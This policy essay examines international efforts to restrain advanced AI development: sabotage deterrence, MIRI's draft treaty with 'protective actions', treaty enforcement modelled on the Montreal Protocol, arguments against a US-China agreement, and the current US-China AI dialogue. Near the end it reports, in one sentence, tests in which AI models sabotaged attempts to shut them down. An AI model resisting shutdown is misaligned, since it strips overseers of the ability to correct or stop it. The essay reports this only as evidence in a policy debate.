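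Sabotage is least useful against projects that are small or spread over many sites, because attackers have to find them first. It also gives developers a reason to hide or disperse their chips, which makes inspection harder. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that the largest projects still need conspicuous data centres. *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence by sabotage to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make smaller projects more capable. The original proposal relied on future AI tools to help verify dispersed work, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet.

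In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Since then, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and a much larger war has begun. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states that stability under threats of sabotage requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing. In Iran, the use of force greatly reduced what other governments could see.

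### Force under a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, which contains the 16-chip rule, would allow force only as part of a wider enforcement system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a council that other powerful states might later join. The coalition would control chip exports, pressure violators with sanctions and visa bans, and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to develop superintelligence.

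The draft calls such disruptions "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence could sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or destroy its hardware. It would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it could not use the action as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

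These provisions answer some of the objections to MAIM. Members would agree beforehand on what work is forbidden, starting with any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would help establish the facts. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, had argued that sabotage alone would not harm a determined state enough to deter it. Under the treaty, that state would also lose its supply of new chips and might face sanctions from most of the world.

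"Credible evidence" could still cover very different levels of proof. If members attacked every site that failed two independent checks in the example at the start, a third of their targets would be innocent. They could attack only sites that had also refused an inspection. If guilty sites refused three times as often as innocent ones, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 67 to 86 per cent, but one target in seven would still be innocent. An agreement could set a high standard for destroying hardware and a lower one for a temporary shutdown, which members can reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

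The provisions are also much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which lead the coalition. If either broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to stop it, and the two would have to weigh every protective action against the risk of nuclear war.

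## Can an agreement hold if some states stay outside or sign in bad faith?

An agreement can fail even if every member keeps it. If cautious states slow down while a reckless one stays outside, the reckless state may take the lead and build the dangerous system the others gave up. MIRI acknowledges this problem in an essay on states outside its proposed treaty. A state that signs but secretly carries on creates the same danger, while the other members believe it has stopped.

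### When only the leader slows down

Estimates of how long a lead would last if only one side paused differ by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up, because copying the leader gets slower as the gap closes.

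Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind and at first gains about 17 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from copying. Copying yields less as the gap closes, so the follower gains only 10 points a month at the halfway point and 3.4 near the end. If all 17 points a month came from its own research, it would close the gap in six months, which matches the lower estimate.

The 12-month figure is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, and calculated from them that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share, and in a simpler version of the model it would be 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag.

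A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the model, it stays ahead if it spends at least 0.85 per cent of its compute on making AI models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. This is possible only because the follower's own research is so slow in the model. Even then, the leader's advantage shrinks, leaving it almost no time to react.

Some domestic safety rules could make the world more dangerous if a rival keeps racing. The table gives Gan's estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe. The scenario starts with AI that automates AI engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

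| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
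| Makes its researchers use older AI models | 87% | 97% |

Without a follower, the last two rules would lower the risk from the leader's programme from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and its models are equally powerful but backed by less safety research. An early pause avoids this, because the leader learns about safety while its models are still relatively weak.

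The increase in risk depends on the middle column's assumption that whoever finishes first makes both programmes safe, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other. In the last column, the risk ceiling makes no difference and the rule on older models helps slightly. Gan also fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so the follower never responds to the leader's restraint. The model is therefore a good reason to check how a domestic rule affects foreign competition, but it is not evidence that such rules generally increase risk.

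An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent risk, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7 per cent.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

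No world government can force states to join or keep an environmental treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty's own terms must therefore make joining better than staying out and complying better than cheating. Members must also want to carry out any punishment they threaten, or nobody will believe the threat.

Trade measures can hold an agreement together if enough states take part. Suppose ten states are considering a treaty that costs each member 4. Every member refuses some trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 1 per member. If only three states join, a member that leaves saves 4 and loses only 2 in trade, so the treaty collapses. If six join, a member that leaves would save 4 but lose 5, so all six stay. The four outsiders each lose 6 in trade, which is more than the cost of membership, so they join too.

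The difficulty is getting six states to join. A minimum participation clause solves this by delaying all obligations until enough states have ratified, so an early member risks nothing if the others fail to follow.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which Barrett criticised, had such a clause but no trade measures against outsiders. The United States signed it but never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave, which it could do before any penalty applied.

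### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that did what Barrett recommends. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

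The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Members then stopped trading CFCs with non-members and restricted imports of their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These measures protected members' own companies from competitors who might otherwise have moved production abroad, so the threat to impose them was credible. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992.

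In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay for new equipment in poorer countries, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member state of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

Some members of the Montreal Protocol broke its rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, and smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States in the mid-1990s. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline for phasing out the chemicals. Other members restricted Russia's exports of them, and donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

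The most serious known violation came later and involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. By 2010, reported production was close to zero. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain such a rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

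Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in East Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They concluded that emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

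China's government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal factories and promised better monitoring, though it reported finding far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

No evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered the production. The case shows that outsiders can expose a violation in a closed country without its permission, and that its government may then act. But outsiders took about five years to notice the violation and another year to trace it. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but it would be too long for an AI agreement with a response window of months. Computing also releases no gas that a foreign station can measure.

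### Chips as the benefit to withhold

MIRI's draft treaty would apply similar incentives to AI. Members could use the coalition's supervised chips for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, which would prevent companies outside the treaty from undercutting members' companies by skipping safety work.

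Access to chips is a strong incentive to join because few companies supply them. Besides ASML and TSMC, MIRI names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the South Korean and American companies that dominate the market for fast memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their main suppliers would leave an outsider with almost no way to make leading chips.

Denying chips to outsiders works much less well if China is one of them. China already has many chips and is building its own industry, so it is the state best able to replace what the coalition withholds. Denial also costs the coalition's companies sales, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade measures protected members' companies. A government under pressure from its chipmakers may therefore grant exceptions, as Washington did with Nvidia's H200 chip.

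Staying outside an AI treaty becomes easier as China develops its own chips, whereas joining the Montreal Protocol became cheaper as companies developed substitutes for CFCs. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that the West's control of bottlenecks such as chips has a half-life of five to ten years. At that rate, between a quarter and a half of it would remain after a decade. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the half-life figure, so the figure needs checking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but he was defending his government's policy.

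An AI treaty would also need a much higher minimum participation than the Montreal Protocol did. Each tonne of CFCs adds a little damage, so a treaty covering two-thirds of them does about two-thirds of the good. But if a third of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips stayed outside an agreement, and all were as fast as an H100, they could still complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than five days. Even 1 per cent of the world's chips could do it in under five months. The states with most of the chips therefore have to join at the start, and other states have to remain unable to build up a large stock.

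MIRI also worries that researchers would move to countries without limits, or that members would secretly pay for work there. Its draft agreement would bar members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research anywhere. It would provide funding for former AI developers to do safer work, and people who broke the ban could face arrest. A ban on teaching and publishing would be hard to reconcile with free speech in many democracies, including the United States.

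Under the draft treaty, a member that wants to leave would have 12 months to help make its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets harmless. That is much stricter than the three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state determined to build superintelligence has little reason to cooperate. The draft would allow sabotage or force against such a state, even if it never joined. The legal case for acting against a state that never joined is weaker, because a treaty cannot normally impose duties on a state without its consent, but members can refuse to sell it chips without that consent.

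### The case against signing with China

Dodge and Hochberg argue in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy that China would be more dangerous inside an agreement than outside it. They say Beijing accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to escape the obligations. Courts, journalists and employees make it hard for the US government to ignore a treaty it has signed, while the Communist Party controls the institutions that would have to enforce one in China. They conclude that a treaty would restrain only the Americans, and that China, which is behind in leading models and chips, would use the time to catch up.

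They find the same pattern in earlier treaties. Germany rearmed in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but lacked the will to stop it. The Soviet Union broke arms-control agreements that American institutions made the United States keep. Dodge and Hochberg add that treaties stopped Americans from learning about the forbidden weapons, while the side that cheated kept learning. More recently, China promised in a January 2020 trade deal to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to, though the pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

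Inspection games make the argument more precise. Suppose that leaks and journalists would expose 60 per cent of secret projects in an open country but only 20 per cent in a closed one, and that a country would lose as much by being caught cheating as it would gain by succeeding. A 50 per cent chance of exposure would then deter cheating. Without inspections, the treaty would deter only the open country, as Dodge and Hochberg fear.

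Instead of a treaty, some people want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, cloud access and expertise. An advantage of this policy is that the United States gives up none of its own progress if smugglers defeat an export control, whereas it may have stopped advancing its own AI for nothing if China secretly breaks a treaty.

### Replies to the objection

Verification is supposed to make trust unnecessary. Suppose that inspectors in the example would find 40 per cent of the projects that would otherwise stay secret. China's chance of exposure would then rise from 20 to 52 per cent, enough for the treaty to deter both countries. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections cannot work because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. This objection is strong against rules on how people use a model, but weaker against a limit on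 large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and check what the chips are used for. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it should be able to track them better with inspectors inside China.

Closed states have also complied with demanding treaties. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors present. Russia violated the treaty later, after those inspections had ended. This fits the view that inspections matter more than a government's character, though Soviet policy had also changed under Gorbachev.

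China also has its own reasons to want limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that an official Chinese safety framework covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control over AI. The Chinese Communist Party puts great effort into political control, so it has an obvious reason to fear a system it cannot control. But the framework does not show how much China's leaders would give up to avoid these dangers.

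Gan's model supports part of the objection, because the weaker country has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the current balance. Cooperation ends at month 18.9 if each country would get half of strategic control, at month 10.8 if the leader would get 55 per cent, and at month 25.7 if the follower would. Better terms for China might therefore make cheating less attractive, though they would be unpopular in Washington.

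Other governments can question American compliance too. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexicans on death row and had to review their cases. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that this ruling did not bind state courts, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. The United States also blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A country asked to limit its AI programme has a more direct warning in the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

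These cases weaken the claim that the rule of law guarantees American compliance. A large project is still probably easier to hide in China than in the United States, so the same inspections may leave more doubt about Chinese compliance. Dodge and Hochberg are right that an unverified promise would be a poor basis for restraint. But their alternative leaves both countries racing. They themselves describe tests in which AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and an American victory in the race would not remove that danger.

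### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The current US-China talks are far from the agreement that either side of this dispute has in mind. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in the United States in September, during trade negotiations. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising one "in November 2026".

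On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). United Daily News reported that the next round of talks would be on 27 November. Public reports up to early December do not show whether that round took place or whether the incident channel is working. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) suggests that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

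The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying only that Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Washington has not said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. It is therefore almost impossible to say what would count as a violation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

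American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without involving agencies that could test or regulate models.

Asia Society found in July 2026 that both governments still separated technical expertise from authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models, but only with developers' consent, and it cannot stop a release. In April the White House removed the center's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more influence but a narrower focus. Treasury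 Secretary Bessent has the president's confidence, but his department has little experience with AI.

China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, planning commission and security services each control part of AI policy. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct these bodies. China's counterpart to the American testing centre is a network of research institutes that does not itself test models, although some of its members do. A promise from either delegation might therefore fail even if both leaders were sincere, because neither delegation could ensure that its country kept it.

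Asia Society suggests starting with narrow risks that both governments already recognise, such as AI help with nuclear or biological weapons. Neither wants a terrorist or another state to get that help. The two governments could share methods of testing for these dangers without giving up any of their own AI development, so they would have much less reason to cheat than under a limit on training.
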